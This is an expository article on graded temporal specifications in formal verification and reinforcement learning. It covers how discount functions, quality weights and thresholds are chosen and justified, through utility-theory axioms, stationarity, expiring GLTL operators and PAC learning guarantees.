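# The choice of discount functions, quality functions and thresholds in graded temporal specifications

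## Discounts, quality functions and thresholds in temporal specifications

A temporal specification is a formal statement of how a system should behave over time. For example, it might require a server to answer every request, or a robot to visit one room before another and stay out of a third. Engineers write these specifications in temporal logic, most often linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. They use them to check designs for errors, to build controllers automatically from requirements and, more recently, to set tasks for reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error. In classical LTL, a run of the system either satisfies the specification or violates it.

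A graded temporal specification gives each run a satisfaction value, usually between 0 and 1, instead of a verdict of true or false. The designer must choose numbers that set how fast this value falls with delay, how much a second-best outcome is worth, and what score is good enough. LTL does not include these numbers, and researchers disagree about where they should come from.

### Temporal logic and Markov decision processes

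The stock example in this literature is a system that receives requests and issues grants. At each step two basic statements, "req" and "grant", are each true or false, and a run is an infinite sequence of such steps. LTL joins basic statements with "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and adds four temporal operators:

- X grant ("next") holds if a grant comes at the following step.
- F grant ("eventually") holds if a grant comes now or at any later step.
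- G ¬grant ("always") holds if there is no grant now or at any later step.
- ¬grant U req ("until") holds if a request comes at some step and no grant comes before it.

Operators nest. "Every request eventually gets a grant" becomes G(req → F grant).

Requests usually arrive at random, and the standard model for acting under chance is the Markov decision process (MDP). *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), which provides test environments for agents that learn from LTL formulas, defines an MDP by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, a discount factor and a distribution over starting states. For the server, a state records whether a request is waiting, the actions are to grant or to hold back, and new requests arrive at random. A policy is a rule that, in each situation, picks an action or gives each action a probability.

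In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function assigns a number to every step, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. A reward t steps away counts γ^t as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is a constant below 1. With an LTL specification, the best policy is instead the one with the highest probability of making the formula true. Each state has a list of the basic statements that are true in it, so every run produces a sequence of these lists, on which the formula is true or false.

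Suppose one policy for the server issues a grant one step after each request, while another lets requests pile up and issues one grant every thousand steps. Both satisfy G(req → F grant) with probability 1, so both are optimal under this specification, because F grant is true whenever a grant follows, however far off.

A designer can work around this by writing out deadlines with X, for example by requiring a grant in one of the next three steps. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Formally Reasoning About Quality*, object that any such formula divides the future into finitely many "near" zones and one unbounded "far" zone, although nearness is a matter of degree. They also want to distinguish runs that differ in ways other than delay, such as a run with a grant from one with a denial, or a run with prompt answers from one with no requests. They therefore define two extensions of LTL,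 one for delay and one for the quality of different outcomes.

### Discount functions

The logic for delay is LTL-disc, which the same three authors also treat on its own in Almagor, Boker and Kupferman's *Discounting in LTL* (2014). It keeps the ordinary operators and adds a discounting "until", U_η, for each discount function η. A discount function gives every delay i = 0, 1, 2, … a number in [0,1], and it has to meet only two conditions: it strictly decreases, and it tends to 0. The value of φ U_η ψ on a run is

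sup over i ≥ 0 of min{ η(i)·[ψ at i], min over j < i of η(j)·[φ at j] }

where [ψ at i] is the satisfaction value of ψ on the run from step i onwards, and "sup" is the highest value, or the limit that the values approach. To evaluate the expression, pick a step i and multiply the value of ψ there by η(i). Set beside it the discounted values of φ at all the steps before, and keep the lowest number. Then look for the i that makes the result as high as possible.

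"Eventually p" with a discount, F_η p, is the case where φ is "true". Since η decreases, the factors at earlier steps are always larger and never determine the minimum. F_η p therefore equals η(i), where i is the first step at which p holds, or 0 if p never holds. Negation subtracts a value from 1, so the discounted "always", G_η p, equals 1 − η(i), where i is the first step at which p fails. A later failure gives a higher value, and a run without any failure scores 1.

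The specification for the server can now be G(req → F_η grant). "Or" takes the higher of two values, "and" takes the lower, and the undiscounted G takes the lowest value over all steps, so the value of a run is η of its longest wait. A run with a million one-step waits and a single ten-step wait has value η(10), however good the service is afterwards. A reward function would instead add up the good and bad steps. Almagor and colleagues draw the same contrast with Mandrali's earlier discounted version of LTL, which takes a discounted sum.

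*Discounting in LTL* offers two sample families of discount function, λ^i for a constant λ between 0 and 1, and 1/(i+1). Some values of each:

| Delay in steps | 0.9^i | 0.99^i | 1/(i+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 1000 | practically 0 | 0.00004 | 0.001 |

All three discount functions give a shorter wait a higher value than a longer one, but they otherwise have little in common. Of the three, 1/(i+1) gives the lowest value to a ten-step wait and the highest to a thousand-step wait. They all meet both conditions, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one over another.

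Discounted value need not fall to 0. In one variant it tends to another number, such as ½, for a designer who is ambivalent rather than pessimistic about the far future. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) narrows the choice by allowing only exponential discounting, with a factor below 1 on every temporal operator, including "next". The designer then chooses a constant λ for each operator and cannot use an undiscounted "eventually".

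### Quality functions

LTL[F] is the logic for the worth of outcomes, where F is a set of functions, not the "eventually" operator. In place of "and", "or" and "not", it allows any functions that take values in [0,1] and return a value in [0,1]. The minimum, the maximum and 1 − x give the usual connectives. The examples mostly use two other functions. The quality operator ∇_λ multiplies a value by a constant λ, and the weighted average φ ⊕_λ ψ equals λ times the value of φ plus (1 − λ) times the value of ψ.

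A formula from Almagor, Avni and Kupferman, in *Automatic Generation of Quality Specifications*, shows the quality operator at work:

G(req → (X grant ∨ ∇_½ F grant))

Suppose a grant comes at the step after the request. Then X grant has value 1, the second half has value ½, and "or" takes the higher, 1. If the grant comes only later, X grant has value 0 and the second half still gives ½. If it never comes, both halves are 0. G takes the lowest result over all requests, so a run scores 1 when every grant is immediate, ½ when at least one is late and none is missing, and 0 when any is missing. The constant distinguishes only prompt grants from late ones, so a wait of two steps and a wait of a thousand both give ½. To make the score depend on the length of the wait, the designer must also discount the F, which means choosing an η as well as the λ.

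The weighted average suits requirements with parts. In *Formally Reasoning About Quality* the system should grant at once and keep the grant up for two steps:

G(req → (grant ⊕_¾ X grant))

A grant at the moment of the request scores ¾ + ¼ = 1 if it lasts through the next step and ¾ if it does not. A grant that arrives one step late scores ¼.

Almagor and Kupferman (2016), in *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments*, use the same formula for the same purpose with ⅔ in place of ¾, so the three scores become 1, ⅔ and ⅓. Neither paper gives a reason for its weight. *Formally Reasoning About Quality* also has a simpler request formula, without the wish for a two-step grant, in which the late grant is worth ¾. These formulas are illustrations, so it would be unfair to expect a defence of each constant, but they are a fair sample of how such constants are chosen.

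The designer also has to choose the shape of the function, and a mistake here can go unnoticed. Suppose a vending machine must always have coffee or tea, and ought to have both. Multiplying the "both" part by ¾ and joining the parts with "and" caps the score at ¾ even for a fully stocked machine, because "and" takes the minimum. Almagor and colleagues have another operator, ▼_λ, which leaves full satisfaction at 1 and raises the lowest possible score by turning a value x into λx + (1 − λ). With λ = ¾, a machine that runs out of tea once scores ¼. *Automatic Generation of Quality Specifications* uses the same symbol for (1 − λ)x + λ, which gives the same machine ¾ with the same λ, so a quality constant can be interpreted only together with its function.

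Basic statements can also be graded. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) turn graded formulas into rewards for a learning agent. Their method builds a small machine that tracks a formula's satisfaction value and, at every step, rewards the agent with that value multiplied by a weight the designer chose for the formula. In the cartpole task, where a cart must balance a pole, "balanced" equals 1 for an upright pole and falls linearly to 0 at an angle of 0.209. The formula for staying balanced gets weight 4, and the formula for reaching and keeping the goal position gets weight 2. To measure how well the trained agent did the task, they average the two with equal weights.

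### Thresholds, worst cases and averages

A threshold t turns a satisfaction value back into a yes-or-no verdict on whether the value is at least t. Thresholds are nearly unavoidable in LTL-disc. An LTL[F] formula can take only finitely many values, so an algorithm can find a system's exact score by trying each one. Because a discounted formula can take infinitely many, Almagor and colleagues solve the threshold question exactly but only approximate the score itself, to any desired accuracy.

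A threshold t sets a maximum waiting time only in combination with a discount function η. For example, with t = 0.3, the formula F_η grant passes if a grant comes within 11 steps when η(i) = 0.9^i, within 119 steps when η(i) = 0.99^i, and within 2 steps when η(i) = 1/(i+1).

Computational limits also affect these choices. According to *Discounting in LTL*, the checking procedure needs fewer states the faster η tends to 0, which is a reason to discount steeply regardless of what the system is required to do. The procedure still works if formulas can multiply values by λ. However, model checking becomes undecidable if formulas can combine a weighted average with even one discount function.

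The values so far are for single runs. A system has many runs, and their values can be combined into a value for the system in more than one way. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman take the worst-case value, which is the lowest value of any run. For an environment that behaves randomly, Almagor and Kupferman also consider the highest value that the system reaches with probability 1 and the expected value. Alur and colleagues likewise score a policy in an MDP by its expected satisfaction value.

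Worst-case and expected values can differ widely. Almagor and Kupferman add a second requirement to their request formula: if requests eventually stop for good, the system must never have granted at two successive steps. A system designed for the worst case can therefore never give a two-step grant, since the requests might stop afterwards, and its score on the original formula cannot exceed ⅔. If instead a request arrives at each step with some fixed positive probability, the requests stop for good with probability 0, and a system that always gives the full two-step grant has an expected value of 1.

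Their other example is a controller that must replace a battery once during a run of k steps. It can do so only at stations, and each step is a station with probability p. Early replacement wastes battery life, so a replacement at step t scores t/k. Passing up every station scores 0, and a run with no stations scores 1. The controller with the best worst case replaces the battery at the first station. This guarantees a score of at least 1/k, but the expected value tends to 0 as runs get longer. A controller that ignores all stations in the first half of the run has an expected value that tends to ½, whatever p is. A controller that waits for the last step has an expected value of (1 − p)^k + p, which on long runs is about 0.9 if p = 0.9 and about 0.3 if p = 0.3. Both of these controllers have a worst-case value of 0.

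Almagor and Kupferman also combine the two approaches, and look for the system with the highest expected value among those that reach at least t with probability 1. In the battery example, there is always some chance that no more stations will come, however many the controller has passed, so it can only guarantee a value above 0 by taking the first station. It can't guarantee more than 1/k, because the only station may come at the first step. Requiring even 1/k with probability 1 therefore gives up almost all of the expected value.

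### Three senses of "arbitrary"

Critics often call the numbers in graded specifications arbitrary. The word covers at least three different complaints.

One criticism is that the formalism does not fix the numbers. LTL-disc admits every function that strictly decreases to 0, and LTL[F] admits every function over [0,1]. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman present this freedom as a merit. They write that "Quality is a rather subjective issue", and their logic lets users express quality according to the importance they give to security, delay and other factors. The criticism is weak, because programming languages do not fix the constants in programs either.

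Choosing another number that is no better supported can change behaviour, depending on the formula and the environment. For F_λ p alone, in an environment without chance, the quickest route to p is best under every λ. But Alur and colleagues consider F_λ p ∧ G_λ q, which asks for p soon and for q to last. The best policy tries to keep q true until step log_λ 0.5 and only then heads for p. That step is about 7 for λ = 0.9 and about 69 for λ = 0.99. The weights on the two-step grant are an intermediate case. With either ¾ or ⅔, a prompt one-step grant beats a late one, and the order flips only if the weight drops below ½. But the size of the gap between the two grants depends on the weight, which can matter to a system that maximises an average.

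The third complaint is that no fact about the stakeholder, the person the system is meant to serve, determines the number. This is true of some examples but not others. *Formally Reasoning About Quality* describes two servers that send messages, one twice as fast as the other, and gives the faster one weight ⅔ in the overall score. That weight follows from the share of messages each server sends, at least for someone who cares about all messages equally. Nothing similar determines the ⅔ on the prompt grant. A user may be quite sure that a prompt grant is better than a late one but have no view on whether it is two or three times as good. Almagor, Avni and Kupferman expect designers to be in roughly this position, and propose to infer the constants from example runs that the designer has graded.

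A number can be arbitrary in one of these senses and not in another. The formalism does not fix the servers' weight, and the weight may well change what a controller does, but there is a good reason for it. It is a mistake to conclude that, because the formalism leaves a number in a graded specification open, nothing else could determine it.

There are four main views of the numbers. The first is that they state preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's choices between gambles obey certain axioms, a numerical scale can represent those choices, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) builds on this result to work out when a goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards. The second is that they are aids to learning, which the designer sets so that an agent can find a good policy from limited experience. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*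 (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) takes this approach, using operators that have a constant chance of expiring at each step. The third would replace the numbers with orderings. In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025), a person only compares runs two at a time, and the method recovers a ranking of temporal goals. The fourth, sceptical view is that graded logics only move the difficulty of reward design. Almagor and colleagues, in their paper on generating specifications, report a similar criticism of formal methods in general, that they only shift the hard work from building a correct system to writing a correct specification.

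## The view that the numbers state preferences

A run with a late grant scores ½ under the request formula with ∇_½. On the first view, that ½ describes the preferences of the person who uses the server, and it can be factually wrong. The designer finds the number by observing the person's choices. Decision theorists have worked out which choices to observe and how consistent they must be for a single number to describe them.

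Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, hold a general form of this view. They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. They treat rewards and values like expressions in a language, which refer to preferences between policies. On this view, two reward functions that put all policies in the same order mean the same thing, even if their numbers differ.

### Choices between lotteries

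Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered a person who chooses between lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. For the server's user, the outcomes could be a prompt grant, a late grant and no grant. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
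- Independence: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a chance p of A, and otherwise C, to the same chance of B, and otherwise C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A person's preferences obey all four conditions if and only if some utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, always gives the preferred lottery the higher expected utility. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each preserves the preferences, but any other change alters them. Utilities of 0, ½ and 1 for no grant, a late grant and a prompt grant therefore express the same preferences as 10, 15 and 20, but not the same as 0, ¾ and 1.

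Economists were slow to accept the independence axiom. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend it by imagining a choice between two lotteries decided by a coin that has already landed, though nobody has seen the result. Both lotteries give C on heads, so the choice matters only on tails, when one gives A and the other gives B. Someone who prefers A to B should therefore choose the lottery with A.

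A utility function can be constructed from a person's preferences over lotteries. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. By continuity, for any outcome in between there is a probability p at which the person is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The utility of the outcome in between is p. The scale of a graded specification usually runs from 0 to 1 already, so the person's preferences determine every value in between.

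### Quality constants as break-even points

A designer who gives a late grant the value ½ is claiming that the user is indifferent between a certain late grant and an even chance of a prompt grant or none. Many users are not. Suppose a user would accept the delay to avoid a 5% risk of getting no grant, but not to avoid any smaller risk. For this user λ, the value of a late grant, is 0.95. A system that maximises expected value with λ = ½ would pass up a certain late grant for a 60% chance of a prompt one, exposing this user to a 40% risk of getting nothing.

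The G at the front of the formula makes ½ the value of a whole run too, whether one grant in it is late or all of them are. The designer is then making the much stranger claim that the user is indifferent between a run with one late grant among a million prompt ones and an even chance of either a perfect run or one that leaves some request unanswered. Asking the user about a single grant cannot settle whether that is true.

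The lottery test can also distinguish between the weights ¾ and ⅔ that Almagor and his co-authors put on the first step of a two-step grant. The user chooses between a certain, prompt grant that lasts one step and a 70% chance of the full two-step grant, with nothing otherwise. A user who takes the certain grant puts a weight above 0.7 on the first step, which rules out ⅔.

A weighted average cannot represent some users' preferences, whatever the weight λ. It gives an even chance of both steps or neither an expected value of ½. It gives the same value to an even chance of the first step alone or the second step alone, because the two weights add up to 1. A user whose job needs two steps in a row would much prefer the first gamble, so the designer has chosen the wrong function for this user.

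Discount functions have the same interpretation. The function 0.9^i gives η(10) = 0.35, which fits a user who would accept as little as a 35% chance of an immediate grant in place of a certain grant after ten steps. The user would need a 90% chance under 0.99^i and a 9% chance under 1/(i+1).

A user may also have no answer. Suppose the user would accept a delay to avoid a 20% risk of no grant, would refuse it to avoid a 1% risk, and can't decide about the risks in between. In its discussion of completeness, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* distinguishes this lack of judgment from indifference, which is a judgment that two options are equally good. The user's answers place λ between 0.8 and 0.99, and on the preference view there is no further fact for the designer to discover.

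All this assumes that the designer ranks lotteries by expected value. If the designer ranks them by their worst case instead, every lottery with some chance of no grant is worth 0, so a guaranteed late grant beats all of them, and a guaranteed prompt grant beats the late one. There is then no break-even probability, which violates continuity. Any λ strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same ranking. A requirement to reach a threshold t with probability 1 violates continuity in the same way.

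*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* has a related example, in which an agent must maximise one expected reward while keeping another from falling below zero. The agent prefers one lottery to a second because only the first satisfies the constraint. When each is mixed half and half with a third outcome, both mixtures satisfy the constraint and the agent prefers the one containing the second lottery, which violates independence. Defenders of the preference view can answer that people rarely mean such limits literally, since a user who says that a grant must never fail still relies on a server that could lose power. Designers who do mean them literally can give up continuity and rank outcomes by several utilities in order of priority, as in the lexicographic MDPs of *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025).

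### Stationarity

The lottery test gives a separate number for each delay, so by itself it allows η to fall in any pattern. Economists have argued that consistency over time narrows the choice. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) studied preferences between consumption programmes, which list what a person consumes in each period of an infinite future. He proved that a few simple postulates about these preferences imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes.

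Stationarity is the postulate that matters most here. If two programmes have the same first period, dropping that period and moving everything else one period earlier does not change the person's preference between them. Traeger (2012), in *Once Upon a Time Preference*, sums this up as the claim that the mere passage of time does not change preferences.

The function 1/(i+1) fails this test. Suppose a user can have an outcome worth 0.5 now or one worth 0.9 a step later. Discounted by 1/(i+1), these are worth 0.5 and 0.45, so the user takes the first. Ten steps earlier, they were worth about 0.045 and 0.075, so the user would have planned to take the second. With 0.9^i, the second is better at both times, because each extra step of delay multiplies both values by the same factor.

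*A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2015) proves that stationarity and a handful of other axioms hold exactly when the person maximises expected utility with exponential discounting. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) loosens stationarity, allowing the person's comparisons to shift with the starting date as long as a bounded payment at the later date would make up for the shift. It proves that only γ^t meets this looser condition among discount functions that strictly decrease and vanish in the long run, much like those in LTL-disc. Distant payments count for so little that no bounded payment could make up for a lasting shift.

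So there is a case for the restriction to exponential discounting that Alur and colleagues adopt. But many people do not discount exponentially. A person may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, yet take the $100 when the hundredth day comes. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reviews the literature on such anomalies.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* responds by distinguishing expressing a goal from behaving well in pursuit of it. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, similarly treats the axioms as a standard for choice that people with limited reasoning will inevitably fail to meet. This defends the theorems but weakens the claim that choices reveal the numbers. If a user's choices conflict, the designer has to decide which to count, and the axioms do not settle that decision.

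Stationarity also leaves the value of γ open. Traeger describes the rate of time preference in Koopmans' model as a free parameter, and argues that stricter axioms fix it at zero. The argument applies to a decision maker who has a finite horizon and dislikes risk for its own sake, not only because it makes consumption uneven. If such a person ranks lotteries the same way at every date and places no value on early news that is of no use, they must discount future welfare only for uncertainty, not for delay. Someone without that intrinsic aversion to risk can still discount for delay alone.

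### A discount that depends on the action

Koopmans' programmes involve no chance and the person only receives them, whereas an agent in an MDP acts, and chance partly determines what happens next. Pitis therefore starts from preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a state together with the policy the agent follows from there. Preferences between finished runs would not work, because a run in which the agent took a terrible risk and was lucky looks like a success.

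The first four of Pitis's seven axioms are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The other three are:

- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: if two policies produce the same process from a given state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans for what to do after an action in the same way before and after taking it.
- Horizon continuity: following a policy for n steps and then switching to another has a utility that approaches, as n grows, the utility of never switching.

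From these Pitis derives, for an action a in state s followed by a policy Π,

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

where s′ is the next state and E the average over chance. The proof uses the uniqueness of utility. Fix a state and an action. By dynamic consistency, the utility of the plans before the action and their expected utility after it give the same ranking, including for lotteries over plans. Each must then be a positive affine change of the other. The constant that this change adds is the reward R, and the factor by which it multiplies is the discount Γ. Because the argument treats every state and action separately, Γ can differ between them, and nothing forces it below 1 at every step. Horizon continuity only requires the future to fade in the long run.

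In Pitis's example, an agent walks along a cliff forever, on a low, middle or high path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb. The designer assigns a utility of 100 to staying on the low path forever, 0 to staying on the middle path and 50 to staying on the high path. From the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80, and doing so one step later is worth 70. From the high path, jumping down twice in succession is worth 70, and starting one step later is worth 60.

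Suppose the discount γ is 0.9 at every step. One step along the middle path followed by a jump is worth 70, and the jump alone is worth 80, so the reward for the step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. For the high path it must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. A constant reward received forever is worth ten times its size, so the middle path is worth −20 and the high path −30. The designer wanted 0 for the middle path and 50 for the high path, so both the amounts and the order are wrong. Changing γ does not fix the order, because the middle path is worth exactly 10 more than the high path for every γ below 1.

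A varying discount does fit the preferences. Pitis gives each step on the high path a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, so staying there is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. Each step on the middle path gets a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, and all other moves keep a discount of 0.9.

The two paths start in different places, so an agent never has to choose between them. Pitis concedes this, and imagines a designer who compares them from behind a veil of ignorance. But the reversal also occurs in a choice an agent can face. An agent on the high path can stay there, or jump to the middle path and stay there. With Pitis's varying discounts, staying is worth 50 and jumping is worth −2. With a fixed discount of 0.9, staying is worth −30 and jumping is worth −20, so the agent would wrongly jump.

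A fixed discount can give wrong values only to inferior policies. Pitis proves that for any fixed γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the best policy and each first action their correct values. On the cliff, an agent that finds the best policy jumps down to the low path whichever discount the designer uses, but an agent that doesn't find it may prefer a worse policy to a better one.

The discount can exceed 1. Suppose an agent trying to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides to the middle path, where its utility is 80. If steps on the high path have a discount of 1.2, the utility U of trying to stay satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (½U + ½ × 80), so U = 182.5. This is finite because the chance of still being on the high path halves with each step, while the compounded discount grows by a factor of only 1.2. Earlier economists ruled out such discounts by assuming that every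 conceivable sequence of events has a bounded utility. Pitis thinks this assumption is too strong, since a chess program doesn't need to evaluate a game that consists of the same pawn move over and over.

A discount function in LTL-disc depends only on the number of steps, so it discounts ten steps without any response the same as ten steps with a progress bar. If users mind the wait without a response more, the designer has to express that difference elsewhere in the formula.

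### When a reward and a discount exist

The reward hypothesis is Richard Sutton's claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. The four basic axioms are not enough for this if the reward may depend only on the latest step, since they allow a separate utility for every complete run. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add stronger and stronger axioms and work out what form the utility then takes:

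| Added axiom | What it requires | Utility of a run |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the four basic axioms | Any number for each run |
| Memorylessness | The past makes no difference when comparing futures | Each step adds a reward and multiplies the value of what follows |
| Additivity | Earlier and later parts can be judged independently | A plain sum of rewards |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states matter | The difference between two numbers, one for each of these states |

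*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* instead adds a single axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting a step in front of any two histories that could follow it multiplies the difference in their values by a factor γ, which may depend on the step but not on the histories. Given the paper's assumptions about how to compare policies, a reward and a discount between 0 and 1 for each step can represent a person's preferences if and only if all five axioms hold. The reward is then unique up to a positive scale factor, and the added axiom determines the discount. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) has a narrower version of the axiom for designers who want one constant discount.

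The best answer to the complaint that axioms fix the form of the discount but not its value is that the user's choices fix the value. This holds for both λ and γ. For γ, the user compares two lotteries. The first gives A after the extra step with probability p, and otherwise B at once. The second swaps A and B. If the user prefers A to B and is indifferent between the lotteries at p, then γ = (1 − p)/p.

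In practice the question is hard to answer, because γ = 0.9 corresponds to a p of about 0.526 and γ = 0.99 to about 0.503. Longer delays separate the two values more clearly. With γ = 0.99, a grant after 100 steps is worth a 37% chance of an immediate one, and with γ = 0.9 it is worth practically nothing. Another difficulty, noted by Pitis, is that the discount depends on how long a step lasts, just as a monthly interest rate differs from an annual one.

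Some numbers are harder to determine from choices. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives a rule for agents that choose at random but favour better actions. Its constant β sets how strongly they favour them, and according to Pitis no set of axioms determines it. Choices determine only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, so β has no correct value until someone fixes that scale. The discount does not have this problem, because rescaling the rewards leaves it unchanged.

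Some clear goals fail the fifth axiom. In one example, an agent has two states and two actions, and the goal is to take a different action in each state. The best action in the second state then depends on what the agent did in the first, and no reward for single steps can express that. Abel and Ho report a general theorem, which Abel and other co-authors proved in 2021, that every finite environment has some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no such reward can express.

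The server's formula G(req → F_η grant) also violates memorylessness, because its value depends on the longest wait in the run. After a ten-step wait, a future with one-step waits and a future with five-step waits give the same total value, although the first is better on its own. Memorylessness can be restored by adding the longest wait so far to the state and making the reward at each step equal to the change in the run's value. The preference view holds even without a step-by-step reward, because expected satisfaction value still obeys the four basic axioms. But the numbers then describe preferences between whole runs, and a user has to judge them as such.

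*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) explains that, conversely, any reward function and discount factor γ together imply a preference ordering over runs and over lotteries between them. Its example has three runs, in which the agent succeeds, idles or crashes. A designer who sets the rewards and γ decides how much risk of crashing the agent should take for a chance of success, even if they chose γ = 0.99 only because other people use it.

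## The view that the numbers are aids to learning

A designer who takes γ = 0.99 from earlier work usually does so because the learning algorithm needs a discount, without considering preferences over lotteries. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, say that a discount close to 1 is reasonable in finance or healthcare, but that elsewhere γ is only "a parameter introduced artificially for algorithmic purposes", such as making an algorithm converge.

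On the learning view, the real requirement behind a discounted temporal specification is Boolean, meaning true or false of a run. The discount replaces it with a nearby requirement that is easier to learn, so there is no point in asking the user what the discount should be. The designer should set it as close to 1 as the learning budget allows, much as an engineer shrinks the step size of a simulation until the result stops changing.

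### Operators that expire

Littman and colleagues make the case with a small example. An agent starts in a good state and has to remain in good states forever, which is G good in LTL. Each of its two actions keeps it in the good state with probability 1 − ε and otherwise sends it to a bad state, where ε differs between the actions. Repeating an action with ε = 0 satisfies the formula with probability 1, but if ε is one in a billion, the agent eventually enters a bad state, so the probability is 0.

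No finite number of trials can show that ε is exactly 0. After a million trials without a slip, the agent can be confident that ε is tiny, but under G good a tiny ε is as bad as a large one. Littman and colleagues conclude that LTL is "too unforgiving" for learning.

In geometric LTL (GLTL), their logic of expiring operators, the formula G_μ good requires the agent to stay in good states only until the operator expires. Here μ is the probability that evaluation continues after a step. (The paper uses μ in this sense in its worked example, but for the probability of expiring in its later tables.)

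Let V be the probability of success from the good state. With probability 1 − μ the operator expires at once and the agent has succeeded. Otherwise the agent must stay in the good state, which has probability 1 − ε, and then succeed from there, which has probability V again. So

V = (1 − μ) + μ(1 − ε)V, which gives V = (1 − μ)/(1 − μ + με).

The paper gives a looser form with ε in place of με, which makes little difference when μ is close to 1. In both forms, V equals 1 at ε = 0 and falls smoothly as ε grows, so an agent that slightly misjudges ε only slightly misjudges V. The table shows the consequences for three values of μ. Its last column gives the number of trials without a slip that an agent needs to be 95% confident that V is at least 0.95.

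| μ | Average time to expiry | V when ε = 0.01 | Largest ε with V ≥ 0.95 | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.917 | 0.0058 | about 510 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.503 | 0.00053 | about 5,600 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.091 | 0.000053 | about 57,000 |

An action with ε = 0.01 slips after 100 steps on average. An operator that lasts about 10 steps usually expires before the slip, but one that lasts about 1,000 steps usually does not. As μ approaches 1, V approaches the all-or-nothing probability of plain LTL, and the number of trials needed grows without limit.

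V falls as ε rises for every μ strictly between 0 and 1, so the agent prefers the safer action whether μ is 0.9 or 0.999. This is the best evidence for the learning view. On the preference view, 0.917 and 0.091 would be incompatible measures of how much the user values the same action, whereas on the learning view neither number measures the user's values, and the designer can choose μ from the last column.

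To train an agent on a GLTL formula, Littman and colleagues turn the formula into a small MDP whose states track which parts of the task are complete. They combine it with the environment and give a reward of 1 for reaching the success state. In one of their grid worlds, the agent must reach a red cell without touching a blue one and then go to a green cell, and each move goes astray with probability 0.02. The combined MDP has 98 states instead of 25, and the best policy keeps its distance from the blue cells. The extra states also record whether the agent has already failed, which helps with a task in the same paper that no sensible penalty captures.

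For a single operator, GLTL and discounted LTL agree. The probability that F_μ p is still running after n steps is μ^n, which is also the satisfaction value of an exponentially discounted "eventually" when p first holds at step n. On the preference view, μ^n is a break-even probability, and on the learning view it is the chance that a time limit has not yet expired. The two logics differ when operators are nested, and Alur and colleagues object that GLTL has no clear semantics in that case.

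Littman and colleagues point out a side effect of the clock: their policies tend to satisfy formulas quickly, because that leaves less time for an operator to expire, even though F p does not require speed. When two policies are equally likely to succeed, this does no harm and may even be welcome. But if one policy is quicker and another is safer, the value of μ can determine which is preferred, so the designer can no longer choose μ for convenience alone.

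### Learning with guarantees

Discounting also protects against errors in a model when no learning is involved. Suppose an engineer's model of the agent has ε = 0, but the true value is 0.0001. Plain LTL gives G good a probability of 1 in the model and 0 in reality. With μ = 0.9, the two values are 1 and 0.999. Luca de Alfaro and colleagues published discounted logics for probabilistic systems, with algorithms for checking them, in 2003 and 2004, before GLTL.

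Alur and colleagues prove that "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning is possible for their discounted LTL, although earlier work had shown that it is impossible for plain LTL. In PAC learning, the designer picks a tolerance and an acceptable probability of failure. With at most that probability of failure, the algorithm must follow a policy that performs within the tolerance of the best one at all but a limited number of steps. The limit can depend on the size of the environment and of the formula, but not on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know.

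The proof truncates each run after T steps. If λ is the largest discount factor in the formula, later events can change the run's value by at most λ^T. For a tolerance of 0.05, T is 29 steps with λ = 0.9, 299 with λ = 0.99 and 2,995 with λ = 0.999. The agent can therefore treat the task as a game of T steps and receive the run's value as a single reward at the end. To compute that value, it must remember which basic statements were true at each step. Even with one basic statement and λ = 0.9, there are up to 2^29 such histories, more than 500 million, so the theorem shows that learning is possible but does not provide a practical way to do it.

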